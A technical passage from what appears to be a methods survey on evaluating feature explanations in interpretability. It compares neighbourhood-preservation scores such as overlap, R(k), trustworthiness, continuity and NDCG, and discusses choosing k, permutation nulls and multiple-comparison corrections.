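Random explanations would still produce some overlap. Each functional neighbour has a k/(N−1) chance of landing in a random semantic list, so the expected value of Q(k) is also k/(N−1). That is 0.40 in the example. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with k = 10, it is 0.0006. (Minch (2023), in *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization*, prints this baseline as k/(k−1), which must be a misprint because it is greater than 1.)

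Chen and Buja's local continuity meta-criterion (LCMC), from 2006, subtracts the baseline:

$$\mathrm{LCMC}(k) = Q(k) - \frac{k}{N-1}$$

In the example this is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. The drawback is that a perfect result scores only 1 − k/(N−1), here 0.60, and this ceiling falls as k grows. Chance-corrected overlap divides by the ceiling:

$$R(k) = \frac{Q(k) - \frac{k}{N-1}}{1 - \frac{k}{N-1}} = \frac{(N-1)\,Q(k) - k}{N-1-k}$$

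The example gives (5 × 0.75 − 2)/3 = 0.58. Kraemer's *The R_{NX}(K) criterion* documents a function in the coRanking software package that computes this score. The score is 0 for a random embedding, 1 for a perfect one, and negative when agreement is worse than random.

The correction for chance matters when k is a sizeable share of N, but for short lists in a large dictionary it hardly changes the scores, and Q, LCMC and R are nearly equal. The baseline is only the average score expected by chance, so judging whether a particular score could be luck requires a permutation null.

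Jaccard overlap, which the previous section used to compare chunks of text, can also compare the two lists. If two lists of k neighbours share s features, their overlap is s/(2k − s). In the example, a feature with one shared neighbour scores 1/3 and a feature with two shared neighbours scores 1. The average is 0.67.

For any single feature, Jaccard increases with Q(k), so it adds no information. But averages over features can differ. Suppose one explainer gets every neighbour right for half the features and none right for the rest, while another gets half the neighbours right for every feature. Both have an average overlap of 0.5, but the first has an average Jaccard of 0.5 and the second 0.33. Jaccard favours the explainer whose errors are concentrated in fewer features, and there is no obvious reason to count that as better.

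Every score so far depends only on which side of the cutoff a neighbour falls. Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues (2011), in *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?*, object that such scores count a neighbour's move from rank k to k + 1 as an error but not a move from rank 1 to k. In their example, neighbouring pairs are swapped in a row of 20 equally spaced points. No rank changes by more than 4, yet Q(5) still registers errors. They propose separate settings for how far down the order neighbours matter and how large a change in rank is acceptable. The older trustworthiness and continuity scores keep the single cutoff but weight each error by its distance in rank from that cutoff.

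### False and missing neighbours are equal in number

It is natural to assume that trustworthiness falls when there are many false neighbours and continuity falls when there are many missing ones. But with lists of equal length there are always as many of one as of the other:

1. Suppose a feature's two lists share s features.
2. The semantic list has k entries, so k − s of them are false neighbours.
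3. The functional list also has k entries, so k − s of them are missing neighbours.
4. The numbers are equal for each feature, so the totals over the dictionary are equal too.

Lee and Verleysen derive the same result from the co-ranking matrix. Each feature has exactly one neighbour at each rank, so every row and every column adds up to N. The first k rows and the first k columns therefore have the same total, kN. Subtracting the top-left k-by-k block, which they share, leaves the number of missing neighbours in the rows and the number of false neighbours in the columns, so the two numbers are equal.

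In information retrieval, precision is the share of listed items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that are listed. If we treat the semantic list as the listed items and the functional list as the relevant ones, precision and recall both equal s/k, because both lists have k items. An explainer therefore can't have good precision and poor recall under this set-up.

The equality fails when the lists differ in length. Mercorio and colleagues define separate sizes for the two neighbourhoods, and their positive-phi rule can shorten the functional list further. If a feature has ten semantic neighbours and four functional ones, and three are shared, it has seven false neighbours and one missing neighbour, so precision is 0.30 and recall is 0.75. Much of that gap comes from the list lengths, so it does not by itself show a tendency of the explainer.

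### Trustworthiness and continuity

Venna and Kaski introduced this pair of scores in 2001. Trustworthiness adds up how far each false neighbour lies outside the functional neighbourhood:

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \sum_{j \text{ false for } i} (\rho_{ij} - k)$$

Continuity adds up how far each missing neighbour lies outside the semantic neighbourhood:

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \sum_{j \text{ missing for } i} (r_{ij} - k)$$

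The constant in front sets the worst case to 0. In that case, all k neighbours come from the last k places of the other order, and their distances from the cutoff add up to k(2N − 3k − 1)/2 for each feature. In the example, the last two places are 4 and 5, which are 2 and 3 places past the cutoff, so the total is 5 for each feature and 30 for all six. The formula holds for k below N/2, and Lee and Verleysen give a different constant for larger k.

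| Feature | False neighbour | Its functional rank | Missing neighbour | Its semantic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Berlin | 3 | quotation mark | 3 |
| Bracket | quotation mark | 3 | Paris | 5 |
| Quotation mark | bracket | 3 | Paris | 3 |

The three false neighbours are each one place past the cutoff, so T(2) = 1 − 3/30 = 0.90. The missing neighbours are 1, 3 and 1 places past it, so C(2) = 1 − 5/30 = 0.83.

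The difference comes entirely from the bracket feature, whose explanation ranks the Paris feature last even though the two features behave alike. Inspecting the pair might show that the bracket feature is active on parentheses after place names, which its explanation doesn't mention, or only that the two features occur in the same encyclopaedia articles. The score identifies a pair to inspect, but it can't be used to tell which of these is true.

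A flattened sphere is a standard illustration of the two kinds of error in dimensionality reduction. Lee and Verleysen flattened 1,000 points from a hollow sphere with two methods. Sammon's mapping tends to crush the sphere, so that points from opposite sides become neighbours, which lowers trustworthiness. Curvilinear component analysis tends to tear it, so that some close neighbours land far apart, which lowers continuity. Explanations could plausibly fail in similar ways. Vague explanations such as "punctuation" would place features with different behaviour close together, and an explainer that described related features in unrelated terms would place them far apart.

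Choosing the semantic space as the reference would swap the two scores, giving a trustworthiness of 0.83 and a continuity of 0.90. A published value of either score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the reference. Overlap, R(k) and Jaccard are the same either way.

Both scores also work for a single feature. *Channel Charting* (2018), a paper on locating radio users from their signals, computes trustworthiness for each point and then averages the results. In the example, the bracket feature has a trustworthiness of 0.80 and a continuity of 0.40, so it is the first one to inspect. Lueks and colleagues suggest colouring each point on a map by its contribution to the overall quality, which would also work on a UMAP picture of features.

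Software packages don't all use the same constant. *EpiVECS*, a tool for exploring epidemiological data, divides the summed distances by Nk(N − k). In the example, this constant is 48 instead of 30, which changes the scores to 0.94 and 0.90. The two versions give nearly the same scores when N is large and k is small, but not in a small test set.

### Trustworthiness at chance level is about one half

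Random neighbours score far above 0 on trustworthiness. The chance value is the expected score when each feature's semantic list is a random draw of k features from the other N − 1.

A feature at functional rank ρ enters the list with probability k/(N−1). If ρ is greater than k, it then adds ρ − k to the sum. Those distances run from 1, at rank k + 1, to N − 1 − k, at the last rank, and they add up to (N−1−k)(N−k)/2. The expected sum over all N features is therefore

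$$N \cdot \frac{k}{N-1} \cdot \frac{(N-1-k)(N-k)}{2}$$

Multiplying by the constant and subtracting from 1 gives

$$T_{\text{chance}} = 1 - \frac{(N-1-k)(N-k)}{(N-1)(2N-3k-1)}$$

In the example, the chance value is 1 − (3 × 4)/(5 × 5) = 0.52. When N is large and k is small, the fraction is close to N²/(2N²), so the chance value is close to 0.5. Exchanging the two spaces in this argument gives the same value for continuity. *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression* (Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues, 2003) estimated about 0.5 for both scores from random neighbourhoods, in data on 1,410 yeast genes and 1,600 mouse genes.

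The usable range is therefore about half as wide as it looks. Rescaling trustworthiness the way R(k) rescales overlap gives (0.90 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.79 for the example, and the same rescaling gives 0.65 for continuity.

Even after rescaling, a high value may say little about the nearest neighbours. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with k = 10, a trustworthiness of 0.90 means that the average semantic neighbour lies about 1,640 places outside the functional neighbourhood, counting correct neighbours as 0. Two very different explainers could produce this:

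- With one explainer, eight of every ten semantic neighbours are correct and the other two are random features. The random ones are about 8,190 places out on average, and a fifth of that is about 1,640.
- With the other, none of the ten is correct, and all of them are about 1,640 places out. The explanations get the broad subject right and nothing finer.

The overlap is 0.80 for the first and 0 for the second. At this scale, trustworthiness mostly measures whether semantic neighbours come from the right region of the dictionary. It would be 0.9997 even if every list missed its entire functional neighbourhood and contained the next ten features instead.

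Co-activation causes a further problem for rare features. Such a feature never occurs with most other features, and phi ranks those partners by rarity, rarest first, so most of the feature's functional ranking reflects only how common its partners are. If two false neighbours never occur with the feature, the more common one gets the larger penalty, even though the data give no reason to think its behaviour is any less similar. Giving all partners that never occur with the feature the same average rank would remove this effect. Overlap avoids it as long as each feature has at least k partners with a positive phi.

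### Mean relative rank errors

Trustworthiness and continuity don't depend on the order within the neighbourhood. If two lists contain the same ten features in opposite orders, both scores are 1. Lee and Verleysen describe an earlier pair of their own, the mean relative rank errors, which also include changes among the shared neighbours and give more weight to the top of the list:

$$W_{\text{sem}}(k) = \frac{1}{H_k}\sum_i \sum_{j:\, r_{ij}\le k} \frac{|\rho_{ij}-r_{ij}|}{r_{ij}} \qquad W_{\text{fun}}(k) = \frac{1}{H_k}\sum_i \sum_{j:\, \rho_{ij}\le k} \frac{|\rho_{ij}-r_{ij}|}{\rho_{ij}}$$

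$$H_k = N\sum_{a=1}^{k}\frac{|N-2a|}{a}$$

The first error sums over the semantic neighbours and the second over the functional neighbours. An error of 0 is perfect, and completely reversed orders give an error of 1. Lee and Verleysen print each sum in two forms with different divisors, and the version above is the one that fits their constant H.

In the example, H = 6 × (4/1 + 2/2) = 30. The semantic lists contribute 2.5, for an error of 0.08, and the functional lists contribute 4.5, for an error of 0.15, so the functional lists again score worse. The largest contribution to the relative error comes from Paris in the quotation mark's list, which falls only from first place to third but contributes 2/1 = 2. Paris in the bracket's list, which had the largest error under continuity, falls from second to fifth and contributes 3/2 = 1.5.

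This weighting makes sense if a feature's nearest neighbour matters much more than its tenth. Functional similarities estimated from text may be too imprecise for that, since two neighbours with phi values of 0.31 and 0.30 could easily swap ranks on a different sample. Lee and Verleysen themselves later called any such weighting "somewhat arbitrary" and preferred the plain overlap.

### NDCG, the formula from information retrieval

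Mercorio and colleagues score each feature with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which Järvelin and Kekäläinen developed for judging search results. Each item in a ranked list earns a gain for being relevant, and the gain counts for less further down the list. In its usual form,

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{b=1}^{k}\frac{g_b}{\log_2(b+1)} \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{IDCG}}$$

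where g_b is the gain of the item in place b and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible list. Here the semantic list plays the part of the search results.

The simplest gain is 1 for a functional neighbour and 0 for anything else. With k = 2, the two places are worth 1 and 0.63, so the best possible DCG is 1.63. Paris, the bracket and the quotation mark each have one correct semantic neighbour, in first place, and score 1/1.63 = 0.61. The other three features score 1, so the average is 0.81. If the correct neighbour had come second, each of the three would have scored 0.39.

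A graded gain also depends on the functional rank, for example 2 for the nearest functional neighbour and 1 for the next. The average score hardly changes, at 0.82, but the scores of individual features do. Paris and the bracket rise to 0.76 because their correct neighbour is also the nearest functional one. The quotation mark falls to 0.38 because its correct neighbour is only the second nearest. Mercorio and colleagues' paper does not define the gain, so anyone reproducing their per-feature scores has to find the definition in their released code.

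With the yes/no gain, NDCG has the same chance value as Q(k), k/(N−1), because under random explanations every place has the same expected gain and the discounts cancel. NDCG is thus closely related to overlap, but it gives extra credit for putting correct neighbours first. Like overlap, it treats all false neighbours the same, whether they are just outside the functional neighbourhood or 15,000 places away. A low SFAL score could therefore mean either that the false neighbours are all near misses or that the explanations have no relation to behaviour.

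### Which score fits which question

| Score | Six-feature example | Random neighbours | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, Q(k) | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
| LCMC | 0.35 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Chance-corrected overlap, R(k) | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard | 0.67 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.90 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Continuity | 0.83 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Relative rank error, semantic lists | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Relative rank error, functional lists | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0 |
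| NDCG, yes/no gain | 0.81 | 0.40 | 1 |
| NDCG, graded gain | 0.82 | 0.37 | 1 |

R(k) is the best main score for how well explanations pick out the features that behave most alike, because it has a fixed zero and needs no choice of weights. When R(k) is low, trustworthiness helps to show whether the explanations are entirely wrong or are right about the broad subject and wrong about the details. In a large dictionary, an R(k) near 0 with a trustworthiness of 0.90 suggests that only the details are wrong.

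Trustworthiness also suits a researcher who browses features by explanation and wants to know whether features with similar explanations are likely to behave alike. Kaski and colleagues argue that it should take priority in data exploration, because a false neighbour on the display misleads the viewer, whereas a missing one only means a possible discovery goes unnoticed. Their argument holds for casual browsing, but someone who has found one feature behind a behaviour and is searching the explanations for the rest needs to avoid missing any. Continuity is the better guide for that search, together with a list of the features that score lowest on it.

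NDCG is worth the extra choices only if the order within the list matters, such as when a tool displays just the top two or three related features. For comparing two explainers on the same dictionary, overlap would usually work just as well, and it is easier to check by hand.

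## Choosing the neighbourhood size and correcting for chance

Every neighbourhood score depends on k, and the choice of k can determine whether a result looks good or bad. *Unsupervised Functional Data Analysis via Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* (2020), which uses overlap to judge maps of data made up of curves, calls the choice "crucial" for this reason. There is no correct value of k for features, so it helps to know the effects of changing it.

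### Two jobs for one number

k sets which neighbours matter, because overlap ignores any pair of features that rank beyond k in both spaces. It also sets what counts as an error, which is why a drop from first place to tenth is free at k = 10 and a drop from tenth to eleventh is not.

If the 20 equally spaced points in the row from Lueks and colleagues are labelled A to T, and A is swapped with B, C with D, and so on, the five points nearest to I change from H, J, G, K and F to J, L, G, K and H, with ties going to the earlier letter. F drops from fifth place to ninth and L rises from sixth to second, so the overlap for I is 0.8. A larger k doesn't solve the problem, because other points then cross the new cutoff.

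In the score that Lueks and colleagues propose instead, κₛ is the last rank that matters and κₜ is the largest acceptable change in rank:

$$Q'(\kappa_s,\kappa_t)=\frac{1}{\kappa_s N}\,\#\{(i,j):\ \min(\rho_{ij},r_{ij})\le\kappa_s\ \text{ and }\ |\rho_{ij}-r_{ij}|\le\kappa_t\}$$

With κₜ = 4, the swapped row has no errors at all.

In the six-feature dictionary, 15 pairs rank in the first two places in at least one space, and 13 of them differ by at most one place between the spaces. The two exceptions are Paris's positions in the bracket's order and the quotation mark's order. The formula gives 13/12 = 1.08, although Lueks and colleagues say it cannot exceed 1. The score can exceed 1 because, when one neighbour narrowly displaces another, the formula can count both as acceptable while its divisor counts only one. Dividing by the 15 pairs instead gives 0.87.

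A tolerance makes sense for features because functional ranks are estimates from a sample of text. A researcher could rank each feature's neighbours on two halves of the corpus and measure how far the neighbours typically move between the two rankings. If they move by five places, a difference of five places between the functional and semantic orders is hardly evidence against an explanation. However, a tolerance gives the researcher a second number to choose and requires full ranks rather than short lists. Computing plain overlap at several values of k is simpler and also shows when most errors are near misses, because the score then rises quickly as k grows.

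### The overlap expected by chance

Chen and Buja subtract the chance baseline k/(N−1) in their meta-criterion. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves the same baseline, assuming that there are no ties or that the software breaks them at random.

| Number of items | Chance overlap at k = 10 | Shared neighbours expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.0098 | one for every 10 items |
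| 16,384 | 0.0006 | one for every 164 items |

A raw overlap of 0.02 is therefore about twice the chance level with 1,024 items and 33 times chance with 16,384. The corresponding R(k) values are 0.010 and 0.019, so the same raw overlap represents nearly twice as much agreement beyond chance in the larger set.

The proof also gives the spread for a single item, since the number of shared neighbours follows the hypergeometric distribution (the one for drawing without replacement). If the items were independent, the standard deviation of the average overlap would be about 1/N, which at k = 10 is a tenth of the baseline. The real spread is wider because features are not independent. Two neighbouring features are often in each other's neighbour lists, so one chance match tends to come with a second. This is one reason to measure the spread by shuffling.

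The correction changes higher scores very little. A raw overlap of 0.30 becomes 0.293 with 1,024 items and 0.300 with 16,384. Even when overlap is high, scores from dictionaries of different sizes are not directly comparable, because size also affects the score in a way that subtracting chance does not correct.

### Overlap falls as the pool gets denser

*Back into Plato's Cave* measured how the overlap between two models' neighbours changes as the pool of possible neighbours grows. The study gave 1,024 pictures to an image model (DINOv2) and their captions to a language model (OpenLLaMA 3B), then compared each item's neighbours in the two models. It scored the same 1,024 items throughout but enlarged the pool, first to a million and then, with another collection, to 15 million.

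At k = 10, overlap fell from 0.135 with the original pool to 0.008 with a pool of 15 million items. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, and most of that drop, about fiftyfold, had happened by the time the pool reached a million items. Chance can't explain these drops, because correcting for it changes the scores by at most 0.009.

The two models' nearest neighbours match less often in a larger pool because it contains closer neighbours. As the pool grew from 1,024 items to a million, the average cosine between a picture and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and the average for captions rose from 0.50 to 0.76. In a small pool, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car in both models. In a large pool, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose in the image model and a caption about the same make of car in the language model, which are both reasonable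 but don't match.

Overlap doesn't always collapse in a large pool. In the study, overlap at k = 1 between two language models of different sizes stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 up to a million items, and for two sizes of DINOv2 it stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Longer captions of about 500 words raised the scores for pictures and text but didn't stop the decline. Choosing the best layers again at each pool size didn't change the pattern. The drop therefore seems to reflect a real disagreement about fine distinctions that wasn't visible in the small pool.

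Overlap between pictures and captions stayed stable when k was one hundredth of the pool size, or k = 10 for about a thousand items and k = 10,000 for a million. The choice of k also affected comparisons between models. Stronger language models agreed better with DINOv2 in the small pool with k = 10. This trend disappeared with a million items and k = 10, but returned when k was raised to 10,000. A ranking of explainers could plausibly depend on k in the same way.

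Reporting overlap as a multiple of chance makes the problem worse, because the multiple can grow enormously while the overlap itself shrinks. An overlap of 0.135 among 1,024 items is about 14 times the chance level, and an overlap of 0.008 among 15 million items is about 12,000 times the chance level.

Stability across k is only partly reassuring, as a study of a related score, cycle-kNN, shows. In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied this score to 58 models of language, images and three-dimensional shapes. Unlike overlap, cycle-kNN depends on which space supplies the first list of neighbours. For images and language, an average of 57.7% of items passed when that list came from the language model and 56.6% when it came from the image model. Zhang and colleagues interpret this difference as image models converging towards language.

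The gap had the same direction at k = 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50, with a permutation p-value below 0.05 each time. It was smallest at k = 1 and stable from k = 5 upwards. But all these tests used 1,024 items, so they don't establish whether the gap persists in a denser pool. In experiments with artificial data, Zhang and colleagues found that packing one space more tightly than the other was enough to produce a gap, with k = 1 as a degenerate case. So a result can hold across a wide range of k and still come from a difference in density. The semantic and functional spaces of a dictionary may well differ in this way, since short explanations with stock wording lie close together.

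### What a larger dictionary does to k

Features probably behave like the pictures and captions in this respect, because feature splitting produces closer neighbours in a larger dictionary. In a small dictionary, the ten nearest neighbours of a San Francisco feature might include other cities and Californian landmarks. The explanation "San Francisco" alone is enough to place the feature correctly among these, but not to determine which of the other ten San Francisco features in the 34-million-feature dictionary is closest to it.

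An explainer of constant quality would then score lower on the larger dictionary at k = 10 because the test is harder, even if the dictionary's features were just as interpretable and its explanations just as accurate.

| Features in the dictionary | Share of the dictionary covered by k = 10 | k that covers 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1% | 10 |
| 16,384 | 0.06% | 164 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.001% | 10,486 |

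A fair comparison should include a version in which k covers the same share of each dictionary. This adjustment is only approximate, because features don't all split at the same rate. The number of San Francisco features grew elevenfold between the 1-million and 34-million dictionaries, while a proportional k would grow 34-fold. Some of the larger dictionary's extra features also cover subjects that the smaller one missed. The picture study's numbers can't be applied directly to dictionaries, because its original items stayed in place while the pool grew around them.

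The study also tried fixing a radius instead of a number of neighbours. Each item's radius is its distance to its k-th neighbour in a small reference set, and everything within that radius in the full pool counts as a neighbour. The two neighbour lists can then differ in length, so the score is their Jaccard overlap. This helped when several items shared one description. As the number of pictures per caption rose from 1 to 12, ordinary overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while the radius version, which counted all the pictures for a caption as one item, stayed stable.

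Features that share an explanation, such as the 101 labelled "plural nouns", pose a similar problem. A researcher could define neighbourhoods by a radius and count each group of features with identical explanations once. This tests whether the explanations identify the right groups, but not whether they distinguish features within a group.

### Permutation calibration, step by step

The formula for chance overlap gives an average but not a reliable spread. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* obtains both by shuffling. For features, the procedure is as follows:

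1. Compute the score for the real pairing of features and explanations.
2. Shuffle the explanations among the features, so that each feature keeps its behaviour but receives another feature's explanation, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat this at least 200 times. The resulting scores form the permutation null.
4. Put the real score in with the shuffled ones and sort them from lowest to highest. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the threshold τ is the 191st of the 201 scores.
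5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 201. This is the p-value, and its lowest possible value is about 0.005.
6. Rescale the score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

Shuffling takes little computation because the neighbour lists don't need to be rebuilt. The semantic lists keep their shape, including any hubs, and only the item names change. The paper reports that 200 shuffles of 1,024 items took 52 milliseconds on an old graphics card. It recommends 200 because the threshold settled by about 50 shuffles and the calibrated score by 100 to 200.

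R(k) has the same form as the calibrated score, with k/(N−1) in place of τ, but it can be negative. It is zero at the average of the null, whereas the calibrated score is zero at the null's upper edge. If every list has k entries, the average over all possible shuffles is exactly k/(N−1), however many hubs there are. The paper also tests a version of the calibrated score that uses the null's average, and for overlap this version is R(k).

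The choice between R(k) and the calibrated score matters mainly for small sets. Suppose a researcher scores 200 hand-checked features at k = 10 and finds an overlap of 0.10. The baseline is 10/199 = 0.05, and shuffling gives τ = 0.06. Then R(k) is 0.052 and the calibrated score is 0.043. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, the two scores would be almost identical.

R(k) is better for comparing explainers, because it doesn't depend on the significance level and keeps negative values. But unrelated explanations produce a positive R(k) roughly half the time, so R(k) should be reported with a p-value or a null band. The calibrated score already accounts for this, because unrelated explanations exceed τ at most 5% of the time.

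### Correcting for the best of many

Researchers who compare two networks often compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Chance tends to inflate the highest of many scores, even if the networks are unrelated. The paper shows that this inflation can grow roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In its simulations of unrelated networks, the highest score was clearly greater with 128 layers than with 2.

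Correcting each score separately before taking the maximum did not remove the excess, so the shuffle test has to include the selection of the maximum. For each shuffle, the paper applies the same reordering to every layer of one network, recomputes all the scores and keeps only the highest. It then compares the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. The paper reports that agreement between models on neighbours remains after this correction, but most agreement on overall geometry does not.

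The equivalent for features is a search over settings. Three embedding models, four definitions of behaviour and five values of k make 60 scores. If these were independent and the explanations were unrelated to behaviour, the chance of at least one passing a 5% test would be about 95%. The scores from one dictionary are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Since all 60 scores use the same features, one can apply each shuffle to all of them and compare the best real score with the best score from each shuffle. If chance levels differ a lot between settings, as they do between values of k, it is better to convert the scores to p-values first and compare the lowest.

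A search over layers needs a small change because each layer has its own dictionary, so there is no common list of features to reorder. The researcher would shuffle the explanations within each dictionary and then take the highest score across layers.

### What a plain shuffle misses

A plain shuffle tests whether explanations are related to behaviour at all. Almost any explainer should pass, including one that only names the token on which a feature is most active. It is harder to show that the explanations contain information beyond some simple property that shapes both spaces.

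Activation frequency is one such property. The phi coefficient favours partners that are active about as often as the feature itself. Explanations may also follow frequency, if features that are active everywhere get vague descriptions and rare features get specific ones. Suppose that 16,384 features divide into 16 equal bands by frequency, and that both of a feature's lists are drawn at random from its own band. The expected overlap is 10/1,023 = 0.0098, 16 times the plain chance level. Two hundred plain shuffles would almost certainly produce nothing close to it, so the result would look highly significant even though the explanations carry no information beyond frequency.

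Hubs can have a similar effect. Suppose one vague, dense feature appears in 3,000 functional lists and 3,000 semantic lists. If the two sets of lists are unrelated, it will appear in both lists for about 549 features. This alone would add 0.0034 to the overlap, more than five times the chance level. A plain shuffle almost never reproduces this, because the hub would have to be reassigned its own explanation.

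The remedy is to shuffle explanations only among features that share the property. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends such restricted shuffles for grouped data, because a plain shuffle assumes any two items could be exchanged. Restricted shuffles can also control for a suspected cause of agreement. In the frequency example, shuffling within the 16 bands gives a null centred on 0.0098, and the apparent success disappears.

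Shared tokens need the same treatment. Suppose twelve features are all most active on the word "bank", some for finance and some for rivers, and every explanation mentions the word. The features will then be near one another in the semantic space. If they also occur in the same documents, the two neighbour lists will partly agree because of the word alone. Shuffling explanations among the twelve keeps that agreement in the null, so a real score above the null means the explanations also distinguish the finance features from the river ones.

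The choice of null can change the reading of one score considerably. In this invented example, the real overlap is 0.12 in a dictionary of 16,384 features:

| Explanations shuffled among | Average shuffled overlap | Score rescaled from that average |
|---|---|---|
| all features | 0.0006 | 0.119 |
| features of similar frequency | 0.0098 | 0.111 |
| features of similar frequency with the same top token | 0.0500 | 0.074 |

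Frequency explains little of the agreement here, but tokens explain a substantial part.

Matching within very small groups makes a good explainer look worse than it is, because it puts real agreement into the null. A feature alone in its group always keeps its own explanation, and in a group of two, half of the shuffles change nothing. Matching on tokens also removes some credit that an explanation deserves, since "the word bank" may be an accurate description of a feature. A matched result should therefore appear alongside the plain one.

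### What to report

Researchers should choose the main k before computing scores, preferably for a reason outside the data. For example, k = 10 is a natural choice if a feature browser displays ten related features. They should report k with the number of candidate features, because together these determine the chance level and how fine the test is. For dictionaries of different sizes, they should report one comparison at the same k and another with k set to the same fraction of each dictionary.

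A curve of R(k) over many values of k should accompany the main score. Two curves can cross, so a ranking at one k may reverse at another. Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, finds that on 70,000 handwritten digits, t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than a simple linear map when k is below 20% of the dataset size, and worse when k is above it.

The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, as in *Perplexity-free Parametric t-SNE* (2020), so that small neighbourhoods remain visible. *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Stochastic Neighbour Embedding with Isolation Kernel* (2019) instead starts its curve at 1% of the data. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that would be k = 164, and the curve would leave out all smaller neighbourhoods.

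The plot also needs a null band showing the middle 95% of shuffled scores at each k. A second band from matched shuffles shows how much of the agreement simpler factors account for. Each band applies to one k at a time, so the curve for unrelated explanations will leave the band at some k more than 5% of the time. The significance test should therefore use only the k fixed in advance.

A difference between two explainers needs its own margin of error, since both can score far above chance and still be indistinguishable from each other. Treating features as independent makes this margin too small, because neighbouring features share many of the same neighbours. Han handles this problem for maps by dividing the points into 20 blocks of similar points, leaving out one block at a time, and measuring how much the difference changes. On independent samples, this kept the test's error rate for small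 neighbourhoods at or below 0.02, while a test that treated the points as independent had an error rate of up to 0.20.

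## Local and global structure

Researchers say a map has good local quality if it keeps each point's closest neighbours, and good global quality if it arranges whole regions correctly. A map can have one without the other, and a method that is best by one standard can be poor by the second.

### The Swiss roll

The Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, is a standard test for dimensionality reduction. Lee and Verleysen sampled 1,000 points from such a sheet, added three empty dimensions and random noise in all six, and made two-dimensional maps with twelve variants of five methods.

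Classical scaling fits all the distances at once, so the large ones dominate. Its flat map of the roll preserves the overall shape, but the layers overlap, and points from different layers become false neighbours.

Curvilinear component analysis prioritises short distances and can tear the data to preserve them. One variant uses geodesic distances. If the data lie on a rolled-up sheet, these distances follow the sheet in short hops instead of crossing the gaps between layers, so the variant unrolls the sheet. Close neighbours mostly stay together, but points on facing layers, which were fairly near each other, end up far apart.

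| Method | Local score (rank of 12) | Global score (rank of 12) | Average over all k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical scaling | 0.585 (9th) | 0.913 (1st) | 0.863 |
| Curvilinear component analysis, geodesic distances | 0.727 (1st) | 0.816 (8th) | 0.811 |
| t-SNE, random start | 0.704 (2nd) | 0.718 (11th) | 0.717 |
| t-SNE, start from principal components | 0.698 (3rd) | 0.811 (10th) | 0.808 |

The last two rows show that improving either the local or the global score doesn't always lower the other by much. The second version of t-SNE starts from a simple linear summary of the data and uses a simpler optimiser. Its local score is 0.006 lower than the first version's, and its global score is 0.093 higher.

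Explanations could also preserve global structure while losing local structure, or the reverse. Vague explanations place features in the right region of the semantic space but don't preserve which features are neighbours within it. An explainer could instead preserve local structure and lose global structure by describing HTML features and Python features accurately but in such different vocabulary that the two groups end up far apart, even if they are often active in the same documents.

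### Splitting the curve where overlap most exceeds chance

The local and global scores in the table both come from the curve of overlap against k. Lee and Verleysen cut the curve at the k where overlap exceeds the chance level by the most, and average each side:

$$k_{\max}=\arg\max_k\left(Q(k)-\frac{k}{N-1}\right)$$

$$Q_{\text{local}}=\frac{1}{k_{\max}}\sum_{k=1}^{k_{\max}}Q(k)\qquad Q_{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{N-k_{\max}}\sum_{k=k_{\max}}^{N-1}Q(k)$$

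They recommend comparing methods by the local score and using the global one only to break ties, because most people in the field agree that small neighbourhoods matter most. A plain average over all k would give more weight to large neighbourhoods, because there are far more large values of k than small ones. It therefore ranks classical scaling above curvilinear component analysis, much as the global score does.

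The method finds a separate cut for each map automatically. This spares the researcher a choice, but it means that local scores for different maps may not measure the same thing. Back-calculation from the published figures puts the cut at k = 154 for classical scaling on the Swiss roll and at k = 52 for curvilinear component analysis. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the cut for t-SNE falls at k = 1, so its local score of 0.606 is the share of images that keep their single nearest neighbour. The local score for classical scaling on the same images, 0.445, is an average over k from 1 to 218.

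Both scores also include overlap that would occur by chance, especially the global one. A random map with the same cut as classical scaling would score 0.58 globally and 0.08 locally. Rescaling the Swiss roll scores so that chance is 0 gives the first method 0.79 globally and 0.55 locally, and the second 0.61 globally and 0.72 locally. The first method still does better globally and the second locally, but the global scores are much lower than before rescaling.

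The split can leave only one value of k on the local side, as it does for the six-feature dictionary. The overlaps there for k = 1 to 5 are 0.83, 0.75, 0.83, 0.92 and 1. The excess over chance is largest at k = 1, so the local score is the overlap at that k, 0.83. The global score is higher, at 0.87, mainly because overlap always reaches 1 at the largest k. Choosing one cut in advance and averaging R(k) on each side is a safer way to compare two explainers.

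### The area under the curve on a logarithmic scale

Another summary uses the whole curve but gives small neighbourhoods more weight. Lee, Peluffo-Ordóñez and Verleysen proposed it in 2015, and Kraemer, in *Area under the RN_X curve*, gives the formula as

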